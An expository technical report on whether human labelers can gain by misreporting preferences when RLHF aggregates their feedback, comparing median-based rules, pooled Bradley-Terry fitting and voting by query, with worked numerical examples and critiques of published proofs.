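Suppose three people must agree on one number. Their ideal values are 2, 5 and 9, and each likes a number less the further it is from her ideal. If they adopt the average of the reported ideals, honest reports give 5.33, but the third person can get exactly 9 by reporting 20. If they adopt the median, honest reports give 5. The third person's report is already above the median, so raising it changes nothing. She can move the median only by reporting a number below 5, which takes it further from her ideal. Similarly, the first person can move it only by reporting a number above 5, which takes it further from hers. The second person already has her ideal.

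Duncan Black studied this rule in 1948. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), he showed that the median is strategyproof and that it wins a majority vote against every other number. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found that when voters report only their ideals, every strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and never passes up an improvement everyone would accept is a median with fixed ballots added, which excludes averages. For example, adding two fixed ballots at 0 to the three people's ideals of 2, 5 and 9 gives a median of 2, and this rule always picks the lowest ideal.

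The idea extends to several dimensions if preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one dimension does not depend on the levels of the others. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki et al., 2021) describes the strategyproof rules for both one dimension and several. Linear rewards are separable, since a labeler who likes detail gains just as much from more of it whether or not the answer contains warnings.

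Medians entered machine learning through regression, where a learner fits a function to data that people supply. The average of several reports minimises the total squared error, while the median minimises the total absolute error, so a learner who minimises absolute errors is using a generalised median. In 2004, Perote and Perote-Peña proposed a family of strategyproof rules for fitting a line to points in a plane. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) studied people who disagree about the right values and want the fitted function to match their own views. It showed that minimising absolute errors, with a suitable way of breaking ties, is strategyproof even against groups who lie together, provided that each person cares about only one point. According to *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018), the result still holds if the learner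 gives people different weights or adds a convex penalty on the fitted function.

RLHF differs from these settings because labelers report comparisons instead of numbers and care about what the trained system does, not the fitted weights. Some researchers have proposed paying labelers to make honesty worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical and use a median instead.

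### From comparisons to a cautious median

The algorithm is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). The list z(π) gives the average feature levels that policy π produces. Labeler i's reward from the policy is θᵢ · z(π), so the algorithm needs only the weights θᵢ and the feature levels each policy can reach.

The algorithm first fits a separate weight vector θ̂ᵢ to each labeler's comparisons by maximum likelihood. It then draws a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weight vectors that fit her answers reasonably well:

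Cᵢ = {θ : √((θ − θ̂ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ (θ − θ̂ᵢ)) ≤ f}

The matrix Σᵢ is the average of x xᵀ over the comparisons labeler i made, where x is the vector of differences between the two outputs' features. The radius f is roughly √((d + log(k/δ))/n), where δ is the chance of error that the developer accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every set contains the weights its labeler used to answer.

Each set is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, stretched in the directions that the comparisons barely tested. Suppose a labeler's pairs always differed by 1 in detail but only by 0.1 in warnings, and the two differences were unrelated. If f is 0.2, her weight on detail is uncertain by ±0.2 and her weight on warnings by ±2.

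The third step takes one vector from each labeler's set, computes their median separately for each feature, and repeats this for every possible choice of vectors. The resulting collection, 𝒞, contains all the weight vectors that could be the true median.

The algorithm then gives each policy the lowest score it gets under any vector in 𝒞:

score(π) = min over θ in 𝒞 of θ · z(π)

Finally, it returns the policy with the highest worst-case score. It has no penalty for departing from the starting model, so this pessimism is its only protection against poor estimates.

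The preprint gives no procedure for computing the minimum, which may be hard with many features. Replacing each labeler's set with a separate interval for each feature makes the calculation easy. The possible medians on a feature then range from the median of the intervals' lower ends to the median of their upper ends.

### A majority vote on every feature

Suppose the developer has enough data to know every reported weight exactly. Each confidence set then shrinks to a single vector, so pessimism has no effect and the algorithm chooses the best policy for the median weights μ. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that policies can produce any combination of feature levels within a rectangular box (the box assumption). For example, if every level can range from −1 to 1, some policy combines maximum detail with no warnings, and another combines maximum detail with as many warnings as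 possible.

The policy's score is μ₁z₁ + … + μ_d z_d, and under the box assumption the algorithm can maximise each term separately. It sets a feature to 1 if the feature's median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. With an odd number of labelers and no zero weights, the median is positive exactly when most labelers have a positive weight, so a majority vote decides each feature separately.

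This makes strategyproofness easy to prove. A labeler's reported weight on one feature affects only that feature's level, and her total reward is the sum of her rewards from each feature. If the majority agrees with her on a feature, she already gets her preferred level. If the majority disagrees, reporting a larger weight doesn't help, because her vote still counts once. Reversing the sign of her weight can only change the result from the level she prefers to the one she doesn't. Since no false report helps her on any feature, no combination of false reports can increase her total reward.

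The result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because a vote between two outcomes is one of the cases in which honesty is always best. With d features, the policy can end up at any of 2ᵈ corners of the box, but linear rewards rule out most rankings of these corners. Two features give four corners, which voters in an ordinary election could rank in 24 ways, but only 8 of these rankings can come from a linear reward. For example, someone who prefers detail with warnings to detail without them must also prefer warnings when there is no detail.

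The rule also blocks the most damaging lie from the earlier five-labeler case, in which one person claimed to care about a feature that nobody valued. The other four reported zero for that feature, so its median stays at zero whatever she reports. The other four also agree on every other weight, so none of her false reports can change the result.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume in their proof that the median is always one of the reported numbers, but their preprint doesn't specify how to choose it when the number of labelers is even. People usually average the two middle values, which lets labelers benefit from exaggerating again. Suppose four labelers have weights of −1, −0.2, 0.5 and 2 on a feature. The average of the middle two is 0.15, so the policy raises the feature. If the second labeler reports −0.6, the average becomes −0.05 and the policy lowers the feature, as she wants.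 A developer can satisfy the proof's assumption by always using the lower of the two middle values.

Labelers can still gain by trading votes. Suppose three labelers have weights (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). Two of the three dislike each feature, so honest reports set all three features to −1, and each labeler gets −1. Now the first labeler claims to like the second feature, and the second labeler claims to like the first. The policy sets those two features to 1 and leaves the third at −1. Both now get 3, while the third labeler falls from −1 to −5. The protection against coordinated misreporting that Dekel and colleagues proved for regression does not hold here, because these labelers care about several features at once and can give up one to win another.

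### When features come bundled together

If the developer can't set features independently, a single labeler may gain by lying even when the estimates are perfect. Suppose only two outputs are possible, A with features (1/2, 1/2) and B with features (3/4, 0). A has more of the second feature than B but less of the first.

| | Weights | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | (1, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
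| Labeler 2 | (0.6, 1) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Labeler 3 | (0.6, −1) | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Median, all honest | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Median, labeler 1 reports (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.30 | 0.45 |

When everyone reports honestly, the median rule chooses A. Labeler 1 slightly prefers B, so she reports a weight of 0 on the second feature. The median weight on that feature falls from 0.4 to 0, the rule switches to B, and she gains 0.05. Any weight below 0.3 would have worked, including a negative one. Letting the policy mix A and B makes no difference, because one of the two outputs alone always maximizes a linear reward.

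She succeeds because the rule now weighs one feature against the other, so the size of the median matters as well as its sign. Her lie also raises the average reward from 0.43 to 0.55, mostly because labeler 3 strongly prefers B. A lie that benefits the liar does not always harm the group, but a rule that depends on such lies is hard to trust.

Adding the two missing corners of the box removes the incentive to lie. If the system could also produce outputs with features (3/4, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), honest reports would lead it to choose (3/4, 1/2), because both median weights are positive. Labeler 1 would then get 0.95, the most she could get from any of the four outputs.

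Adding features such as length squared makes linear rewards more flexible but violates the box assumption that makes the median safe against strategic feedback. No policy can set the averages of length and length squared independently, because the average of the squared lengths is never smaller than the square of the average length.

### Why limited data bring back the incentive

Finite data make the direction of the median uncertain, and a labeler may be able to resolve that uncertainty in her favor by exaggerating. Suppose there is one feature, with levels from −1 to 1, and three labelers with true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5. The estimates of these weights are exactly right, but the developer allows for an error of 0.25 in either direction.

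| | Estimate | Interval, all honest | Interval, labeler 2 reports 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.2 | −0.05 to 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| Labeler 3 | −0.5 | −0.75 to −0.25 | −0.75 to −0.25 |
| Possible medians | | −0.05 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

With honest reports, the true median could be slightly negative, so raising the feature has a negative worst case. Lowering it would be even worse if the median were positive. The algorithm therefore leaves the feature at 0. If the second labeler answers as though her weight were 0.4, every possible median becomes positive, the policy moves to 1, and she gains 0.2.

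With four times as many comparisons, the error would fall to about 0.125. The second labeler's honest interval would then run from 0.075 to 0.325. The policy would go to 1 even if she answered honestly, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating.

Pessimism creates this particular opportunity, but random error would give labelers an incentive to misreport even without pessimism. Suppose the developer uses the median of the three estimates, and the estimate of the second labeler's weight has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.25. That estimate is negative about 21% of the time, which sends the policy to −1. By answering as though her weight were 1, she nearly eliminates that risk and gains about 0.08 on average.

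The median removes the advantage of reporting a very large weight, and would do so even with unlimited data. Pessimism keeps the policy from relying on estimates that look good only because the comparisons barely tested them. Pessimism alone does not encourage honest reporting, since Pessimistic Social Welfare also uses cautious estimates and can be manipulated. Kleine Buening and colleagues need pessimism for their separate bound on welfare, which requires good data only about the best policy.

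Pessimism also makes the result depend on where zero falls on a feature's scale. If the feature ran from 0 to 2 instead of from −1 to 1, the labelers' comparisons would stay the same, since they respond only to differences between outputs. But the algorithm would leave the unsettled feature at 0, its lowest level, which is what the third labeler wants. The second labeler's exaggeration would move it to 2 and gain her 0.4, twice as much as before. The developer could avoid this by measuring features from a sensible default, such as the starting model's average levels.

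### The bound on what a labeler can gain

Theorem 4.1 of the preprint states that a labeler's gain from misreporting is small if she judges enough well-chosen pairs. Whatever data the others supply, with probability at least 1 − δ labeler i gains at most

c · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

The square-root term is the radius of the confidence sets, so halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons per labeler. Adding labelers raises the bound slightly, because their number appears inside the logarithm.

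The constant c includes the factor 2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB), where L is the greatest length of a feature vector and B the greatest length of a weight vector. This factor is about 5 when LB is 1 and about 150 when LB is 5. It grows with LB because a labeler with a very strong preference picks the same output almost every time, so her answers reveal little about how strong the preference is.

The coverage coefficient κᵢ measures how well the labeler's comparisons determine the value of every policy the system might adopt:

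κᵢ = max over π of √(z(π)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ z(π))

Suppose two features each have levels from −1 to 1. If the labeler's pairs differ by 1 in each feature, and the differences are unrelated, κᵢ is about 1.4. If they differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, κᵢ rises to about 10, and she needs about 50 times as many comparisons for the same bound. κᵢ depends only on the pairs the developer shows her, so she cannot change it by answering differently.

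Most theory on learning from a fixed dataset requires the data to cover only the best policy well. If the data contain little about some other policy, a pessimistic algorithm gives that policy a low score and avoids it. But to bound the gain from lying, Kleine Buening and colleagues compare the policy chosen when a labeler answers honestly with the policy the algorithm would choose given her exact weights. This second policy depends on what the other labelers report, and strategyproofness must hold for every possible report. It could therefore be almost any policy, so her data must cover them all.

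Less coverage is needed if the developer only wants honesty to be a labeler's best choice when everyone else is honest. According to the preprint, it is then enough to cover the policy that those honest reports produce. A labeler who expects others to lie would have no guarantee that honesty is the best choice.

### Where the proof breaks down

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the theorem in three steps. They first show that honesty is best when everyone's reported weights are known. They then claim that it remains best when one labeler's weights are known exactly but the others' are uncertain. Finally, they bound the effect of uncertainty about that labeler's weights.

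The second step treats each feature separately, as in the majority vote. But the confidence sets are ellipses, so a labeler's possible weights on different features may be linked. In an example with three labelers and two features, each with levels from −1 to 1, this lets a labeler gain a lot by lying.

The first labeler has weights (0.1, 1) and the third has weights (−1, −1), and the algorithm has exact values for both. The second labeler has compared only outputs whose two features rose and fell together. Her answers show that her weights add up to 0.2, but any split from (−0.4, 0.6) to (0.6, −0.4) fits her data.

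| If the second labeler's weights are | Median, first labeler honest | Median, first labeler reports (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.4, 0.6) | (−0.4, 0.6) | (−0.4, 0.6) |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| (0.6, −0.4) | (0.1, −0.4) | (0.6, −0.4) |

If the first labeler reports honestly, every policy has a negative worst case except the one that leaves both features at 0. Setting both to 1, for example, scores −0.3 in the last row. The algorithm therefore leaves both at 0, which is worth 0 to her. If she instead reports (1, 1), setting both features to 1 scores 0.2 in every row. The algorithm chooses that policy, which is worth 1.1 to her.

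Her lie works because honestly reporting her weight of 0.1 on the first feature would limit the median for that feature to 0.1. In the last row, the second labeler's strong liking for the first feature could then not offset her own dislike of the second. Exaggerating the weight removes the limit, so the uncertainty about the second labeler's two weights cancels out.

More data do not always solve the problem. Suppose additional comparisons shrink the second labeler's range to a tenth of its size, but she is also closer to indifferent, so that any weights from (−0.04, 0.06) to (0.06, −0.04) fit her data. If the first labeler's true weights are (0.01, 1), the same lie gains the first labeler 1.01. The ranges can keep shrinking this way while the first labeler's gain stays near 1. The result still holds if the second labeler's set is a narrow ellipse instead of a line and the other two labelers'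 weights have small errors. The theorem's bound falls to zero as n grows, so it cannot hold for every set of data from the other labelers, although the preprint claims it does.

The developer can restore the guarantee by replacing each ellipse with a separate interval for each feature. The uncertainties are then no longer linked, and the algorithm decides each feature independently. Suppose a labeler's true weight on a feature is positive, and her honest estimate is within e of it. Her interval extends e to either side of the estimate, so its upper end is positive, and she never helps push the feature down. She can gain only if the lower end is at or below 0, which requires her true weight to be at most 2e. With an odd number of labelers and levels from −1 to 1, she can then move the feature at most from 0 to 1. She therefore gains at most 2e on each feature, and e shrinks as she answers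 more comparisons. The intervals cover more possibilities than the ellipses, so the resulting policy is more cautious.

### How labelers would misreport

A labeler facing this algorithm still has some reason to lie, but only in certain ways. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider weakly dominant strategies, meaning reports that do at least as well as any alternative whatever the other labelers do. In the proof of Proposition 4.3, they argue that a labeler using such a strategy never reverses the sign of a weight, because that could only move the median the wrong way. The labeler may still exaggerate the weight, which keeps the confidence set further from zero. Both lies in the last two examples are exaggerations of this kind.

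According to the proposition, the welfare bound for honest labelers also holds when everyone reports in this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues reason that exaggeration can only make it clearer which direction the majority wants, and so can't make the policy worse for the group. This reasoning can fail when the majority wants something that lowers average welfare. In the example with one feature and true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5, changing the third labeler's weight to −0.9 still leaves the feature at 0 under honest reports, and the second labeler's exaggeration still moves it to 1. Average welfare then falls from 0 to −0.13, although lowering the feature to −1 would have raised it to 0.13. This does not disprove the proposition, because its bound already allows for some disagreement between the median and the average.

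If a labeler exaggerates so much that her answers become perfectly consistent, maximum likelihood has no finite best estimate, so this algorithm also needs a cap on the length of the fitted vectors.

### Tasks with several steps

For tasks with several steps, the algorithm adds up the feature differences over each pair of sequences and fits the weights as before. It scores a policy by the average features of the situations the policy reaches and the actions it takes there. The bound on the gain from lying keeps the same form, with a coverage coefficient based on these averages. It also has the same problem with linked uncertainties, because the proof follows the same steps.

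The box assumption becomes harder to satisfy because earlier actions restrict later ones. A coding agent that has to open a file before editing it cannot set the frequencies of the two actions independently. The constant in the bound can also become very large, since the total reward of a sequence may grow with its length. With H steps, the exponent LB becomes HLB. If LB is 1, the factor rises from about 5 for one step to about 22,000 for ten. Keeping the bound unchanged would then take about 19 million times as many comparisons. This is the worst case, and the factor would be much smaller if the rewards of whole sequences stayed within a narrow range.

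The preprint contains no experiments, and the published abstract by Kleine Buening and colleagues mentions none. Their case for the median is mathematical, and they do not estimate how much real labelers could gain by exaggerating.

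## The case that pooled training is already nearly strategyproof

The median rule needs a separate fit for every labeler and many comparisons from each. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that pooled fitting can already make honesty the best strategy. Under their assumptions, pooled fitting has the same average effect on people as letting a randomly drawn labeler settle each choice the system faces. If labelers always pick the output they prefer, none can gain by lying, but if their answers are noisy, each can gain a little by answering more consistently.

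### What a model does to people

In this setting, the finished system faces queries, each consisting of a request and two candidate outputs, A and B. Write x_q for the features of A minus the features of B on query q, and σ(t) for 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A model with weights θ picks A with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(θ · x_q). Wojtowicz and colleagues define its impact as

ψ(θ) = E[(σ(θ · x_q) − 1/2) x_q]

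where E is the average over the queries the system meets in use. The impact is a list of d numbers. Each number is how much more of one feature people get from the model than from a coin toss on every query.

Labeler i gains θᵢ · x_q when the system picks A instead of B. Her average reward, relative to a coin toss, is therefore θᵢ · ψ(θ). This is linear in the impact ψ(θ), so doubling the impact doubles everyone's gain or loss. It is not linear in the model's weights θ, because doubling them has a different effect on each query.

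Suppose two queries are equally common. On the first, A has 1 more unit of detail than B and the same warnings, so x is (1, 0). On the second, A has 1 more unit of each, so x is (1, 1). A model with weights (0.69, −1.39) picks A 67% of the time on the first query and 33% on the second. Its impact is (0, −0.083), so on average people get the same amount of detail as if a coin toss had chosen between A and B, and slightly fewer warnings.

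| | Weights | Gain from A over B, query 1 | Gain from A over B, query 2 | Average reward from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | (2, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Labeler 2 | (1, −3) | 1 | −2 | 0.25 |
| Labeler 3 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 | 0.08 |

Theorem 1 describes which impacts are possible. If the system could freely set the probability of A on every query, its impacts would fill a shape called a zonotope, which in the example is a parallelogram with corners at (0.5, 0.25), (0, −0.25), (−0.5, −0.25) and (0, 0.25). The shape is symmetric about zero because reversing every choice reverses the impact. At each corner, the system always makes the same choice on a given query, and every labeler's ideal is a corner. Labeler 2 wants A on the first query and B on the second, which gives the impact (0, −0.25) and is worth 0.75 to her.

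A real model has only d weights to answer every query, so it usually cannot set each probability freely. The theorem shows that it can still produce every impact strictly inside the shape. If we ignore changes to the weights that affect no query, the impact is the slope of a strictly convex function of the weights, and this slope takes each value inside the shape exactly once. The edges and corners require the model to be certain on some queries, so it can approach them by making its weights larger and larger but never reach them.

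### A menu for each labeler

By Lemma 2, a rule is strategyproof exactly when the other labelers' reports determine a menu of impacts for each labeler and the rule always gives her the one she likes best. Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt this principle from Barberà and Peleg's (1990) work on voting.

If a labeler gets her favorite item from a menu she cannot change, lying can only get her another item on that menu, so she gains nothing. Conversely, under any strategyproof rule, the impacts she could bring about by varying her report form such a menu. Honesty must give her the best of them, since otherwise she would gain by lying.

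Suppose a majority vote settles each query in the example. Labelers 2 and 3 disagree on the first query and both want B on the second. The first labeler's menu therefore has two outcomes: A on the first query and B on the second, worth 0.25 to her, or B on both, worth −0.75. Reporting honestly gets her the better one. She would prefer A on both queries, but she couldn't get that even by multiplying her weights by a hundred.

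The lemma does not show how to construct such menus. Constructing them is hard because a single impact has to be every labeler's favorite on her own menu. Finding all the rules that achieve this is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a few alternatives, so Wojtowicz and colleagues look instead for families of rules they can describe.

### A vote on each query

Voting by issues, which this report calls voting by query, is a family of rules that look only at which of two outputs, A or B, each labeler prefers on a query and convert these votes into a probability of picking A. An extra vote for A must never lower that probability, and if everyone votes for the same output, the system must pick it. The developer could use a simple majority, require two-thirds for A, or give doctors more votes on medical queries.

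By Theorem 2, every such rule is strategyproof and unanimous. A labeler's expected reward is a sum over queries, and on each query she does best by voting for the output she prefers. An honest report casts all these votes at once. Exaggerating her weights doesn't change the votes, because the rule ignores how strongly she prefers an output.

The median rule also takes votes, but on features, so it is strategyproof only if a policy can set the features independently. Voting by query does not need this assumption, since the system can settle one query without affecting the others. In the earlier example with bundled features, a labeler gained under the median rule by understating one of her weights. In a direct vote on the outputs, the one she prefers wins two to one, so she gets it by answering honestly.

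Economists studied such rules long before RLHF. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, studied how voters choose a subset of objects from a list, as a legislature might choose which bills to pass. They proved that if preferences are separable and voters can bring about any subset, the strategyproof rules are exactly those that hold a separate vote on each object, in which more support never hurts the object. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (1993), found that a monotonicity condition also characterizes the strategyproof rules when preferences are single-peaked. Wojtowicz and colleagues present voting by query as the randomized counterpart of those schemes.

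Unlike these older results, Theorem 2 proves only that voting by query is strategyproof, not that every strategyproof and unanimous rule has this form. Linear rewards exclude many preferences that the older theorems allow. With two features and a thousand queries, for example, a labeler's two weights determine all her votes. A strategyproof rule therefore has to remove the incentive to lie for fewer possible preferences, so other strategyproof rules may exist.

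To hold these votes in practice, a developer would have to know how each labeler would vote on queries that nobody has labeled. The obvious method is to fit weights to each labeler's comparisons and use them to predict her votes, but this introduces the same estimation errors as separate fitting, which the theorem does not account for.

### Letting a random labeler decide

Under random dictatorship, the developer draws labeler i with probability λᵢ and deploys her ideal model. Drawing a new labeler for every query has the same expected impact. The system then picks A on each query with probability equal to A's share of the vote, weighting labeler i's vote by λᵢ. This is a form of voting by query, so random dictatorship is strategyproof and unanimous (Proposition 2).

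By Gibbard's theorem on lotteries, little besides random dictatorship is strategyproof when voters can have any preferences. Here majority voting on each query is also strategyproof, and it can be much better than random dictatorship. In the two-query example, majority voting picks A on the first query and B on the second, which gives each of the three labelers three times as much as a lottery with equal chances.

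Theorem 3 shows that one fixed set of weights can give every labeler the same expected reward as training a separate model for each labeler and choosing among them by lottery. The lottery's expected impact is a weighted average of the labelers' ideal impacts. By Theorem 1, if this average lies strictly inside the set of possible impacts, some weight vector produces it. Each labeler's expected reward depends only on the impact, so it is the same under this one model as under the lottery.

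For example, the model with weights (0.69, −1.39) exactly matches a lottery that draws each of the three labelers with equal probability. Both pick A two-thirds of the time on the first query and one-third of the time on the second. If only the first two labelers took part, the lottery would always pick A on the first query, because both prefer it. A single model could then only come arbitrarily close to the lottery, because no finite weights make it pick A with certainty.

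### Pooled fitting as a lottery

A developer does not have to compute these weights by a special method, because pooled fitting produces them. At the best fit, a small change in any weight leaves the likelihood of the answers unchanged to first order. This gives the equation

E[(μ_q − σ(θ̂ · x_q)) x_q] = 0

where θ̂ is the fitted weight vector, μ_q is the fraction of answers on query q that favor A, and E is now the average over the training queries. If these match the queries the system meets in use, both averages are the same. Rearranging and subtracting half the average of x_q from each side gives Proposition 4:

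ψ(θ̂) = E[(μ_q − 1/2) x_q]

The right-hand side is the impact of a system that draws a labeler at random for each query, with probability equal to her share of the comparisons, and lets her pick. Pooled fitting therefore has the same average effect as this system.

The match holds for overall impact but not necessarily for each query. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. If everyone compares each pair once, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so pooled fitting gives red the highest score although three of the five people rank blue first. Fitting one reward to each color gives the following choices.

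| Query | A random labeler picks the first color | The fitted model picks the first color |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

The model picks red over blue too often and red over green too rarely, but these errors cancel over the three queries, so each color comes up exactly as often as it would with a random labeler. A person whose reward depends only on which color she gets therefore does equally well under both. The example also shows how Proposition 4 is consistent with the earlier result that pooled fitting ranks outputs by Borda count, since the Borda count determines which color scores highest and the match with the random labeler is in how often each color comes up in total.

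Corollary 1 applies this to fully decisive labelers, who always pick the output they prefer. The fraction μ_q is then a count of votes, and pooled fitting has the impact of a voting-by-query rule, so it is strategyproof and unanimous. If each labeler's share of the comparisons is the same on every query, the rule is random dictatorship. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that labelers can manipulate RLHF. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the corollary as complementary to that finding, since fully decisive labelers can lie about which output they prefer but not about how strongly they prefer it.

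### What a noisy labeler can still gain

Suppose that a labeler whose honest answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula supplies a share λ of the comparisons on every query. On a query where her preferred output is better by m, picking it with frequency p earns her λm(p − 1/2). If she answers honestly, p is σ(m). If she always picks the output she prefers, p is 1, and she gains an extra

λm(1 − σ(m)) = λm / (1 + eᵐ)

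She cannot do better, since p cannot exceed 1.

| True gap m | Honest labeler picks her preferred output | Gain per query from always picking it, λ = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.0027 |
| 1.28 | 78% | 0.0028 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.0014 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.0003 |

The gain is at most about 0.28λ. It is small when m is small, because the labeler hardly cares, and when m is large, because her honest answers are already consistent. With k labelers who contribute equally, pooled training is therefore ε-strategyproof with ε of about 0.28/k. This bound shrinks as more labelers join, unlike the bound for the median rule.

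But the gain is small only because one labeler has little influence to begin with. With a gap of 1 and λ = 1/100, honest answers give her 0.0023 per query and perfectly consistent ones give her 0.0050, so consistency more than doubles her influence. This strategy is best whatever the other labelers do, whereas a liar in the earlier examples had to know what the others would report. She might not even think of it as lying, since she only has to pick the output she prefers every time.

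Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the incentive exists in a slightly different form. They let the labeler report a multiple of her true weights and show that a larger multiple is always better for her. No report is best, because no finite weights make her perfectly consistent. In the terms of Lemma 2, she has no favorite item on her menu.

If everyone exaggerates, the result is the same as with fully decisive labelers, who always choose the option they prefer. The policy can then change noticeably even though each person's contribution is tiny. In the earlier example, one labeler valued A above B by 4, two valued B above A by 1.5, and honest answers gave A a 45% share. In a large group split the same way, fully decisive answers would reduce A's share to 33% and lower the average reward.

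The revised version of their paper also bounds how far the model's impact can be from that of random dictatorship when labelers answer honestly but noisily. The bound is the average length of x_q times the average of e⁻ᵐ over labelers, where m is now each labeler's smallest gap on any query. If every labeler's smallest gap is at least 3, the difference is at most 5% of the average length of x_q. With many queries, however, most people will be nearly indifferent on at least one. If everyone's smallest gap is 0.1, the bound rises to 90%, which is nearly useless because no two possible impacts can differ by more than 100%. The limit of 0.28λ on a labeler's gain does not have this problem, because she gains little on queries where she is nearly indifferent.

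Labelers can also trade votes here, as they can under the median rule. Suppose two fully decisive labelers each supply 1% of the comparisons, and two queries are equally common. The first labeler gains 3 from A on the first query and loses 1 from A on the second. The reverse is true for the second labeler. If both vote honestly, their votes cancel on both queries. If both always vote for A, the probability of A rises by 1 percentage point on each query, and each labeler gains 0.01 per query on average. A noisy labeler who lied alone could gain at most 0.0028.

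### When the result applies

The training queries must match the queries the system gets in use. Suppose that people compare all three pairs of colors, but the finished system only chooses between red and blue. One of the three who prefer blue can falsely claim to like green more than red. Red and blue then have 6 wins each, so the system picks blue 50% of the time instead of 42%. The lie has no downside for her, because the system never chooses between red and green. If all three queries were equally common, she would lose at least as much on that choice as she gained on the others.

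A penalty on large weights also weakens the result, even when the queries match. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a penalty of (ρ/2)‖θ‖² shifts the impact by exactly −ρθ̂, which can give even a fully decisive labeler a reason to lie. Labeler 2 in the two-query example gains 1 from A on the first query and loses 2 from it on the second. Under a very heavy penalty, voting for A on the first query mainly raises the model's weight on detail, which makes A more likely on both queries by about the same amount, so she would do better to vote for B on both. Without the penalty, the fit would offset the effect on the second query by lowering the weight on warnings.

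The labelers' rewards must also be linear in features that the model uses and that training leaves unchanged. In the color example, a random labeler never picks green over red, but the fitted model does so 18% of the time. This makes no difference to someone who cares only about how often each color comes up, but someone who is especially annoyed to get green when red was available would be worse off with the model. The result covers her only if the features describe that annoyance.

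Each labeler's share of the comparisons must not depend on her answers. If the developer discards labelers who often disagree with the majority, a labeler could gain by voting with the majority on queries she cares little about, so that her answers on the others still count. Wojtowicz and colleagues first wrote that strategyproofness relies on announcing each person's probability of selection in advance, but the revised version of their paper requires only that the designer fix these probabilities before the reports arrive. Honesty is best whatever the probabilities are, so labelers do not need to know them. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that pooled training already sets the probabilities implicitly, through who joins the labeling pool.

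Finally, the system must choose between two given outputs at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. If it always picked the higher-scored color, it would choose red over blue every time. The false claim about green would then create a tie between red and blue, and the labeler would gain even if all three queries were equally common.

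## The case for treating coordinated false labels as corrupted data

Because strategyproofness covers only labelers who lie alone, it does not rule out vote trades like the earlier one under the median rule. Such a trade can cost the other labelers far more than it gains the traders. In this example, a majority vote sets each of two features to −1 or 1:

| Labeler | True weights | Reward, all honest: features at (−1, −1) | Reward after the trade: features at (1, 1) |
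|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | (−4, −4) | 8 | −8 |
| Total | | 4 | −4 |

When all three labelers vote honestly, the vote is two to one against each feature. If labelers 1 and 2 instead vote for both features, each of them gains 4 and labeler 3 loses 16.

The same trade can also help the group. If labeler 3's weights are (−1, −1), honest votes give a total of −2 and the trade raises it to 2. A majority vote ignores how much each person cares, and the trade restores some of that information. The developer can't tell a harmful trade from a helpful one from the votes alone, because labeler 3 votes the same way in both cases.

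Such deals are hard to maintain. If labeler 1 votes honestly while labeler 2 sticks to the deal, the features end up at (1, −1). Labeler 1 then gets 4 instead of 2, and labeler 2 gets −4. Since no member loses by returning to honest answers, a deal lasts only if the members trust one another, can check one another's answers, or let one organizer answer for all of them.

### When protection against one person covers groups

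A rule is group strategyproof if no group can benefit its members by lying together. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) gives conditions on people's preferences under which every individually strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof.

Choosing a single number is one such case. According to *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (2026), when preferences are single-peaked, any strategyproof rule that can reach every outcome is also group strategyproof. For instance, in the earlier example with ideals of 2, 5 and 9, a group can raise the median above 5 only if someone whose ideal is 5 or less reports a number above 5, and that person ends up worse off.

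With two features, the group can make up for her loss on one feature with a gain on the other. The example above is about as small as vote trading can get. *On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness* (2021) shows that a strategyproof rule with only three possible outcomes is always group strategyproof, and two features already give four outcomes.

### How far a group can push a mean and a median

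Suppose the honest labelers' weights on a feature are spread evenly from −1 to 1, so their mean and median are both 0. A group reports the largest weight the developer allows.

| Group's share of labelers | Mean, weights capped at 1 | Mean, weights capped at 10 | Median, either cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.67 |

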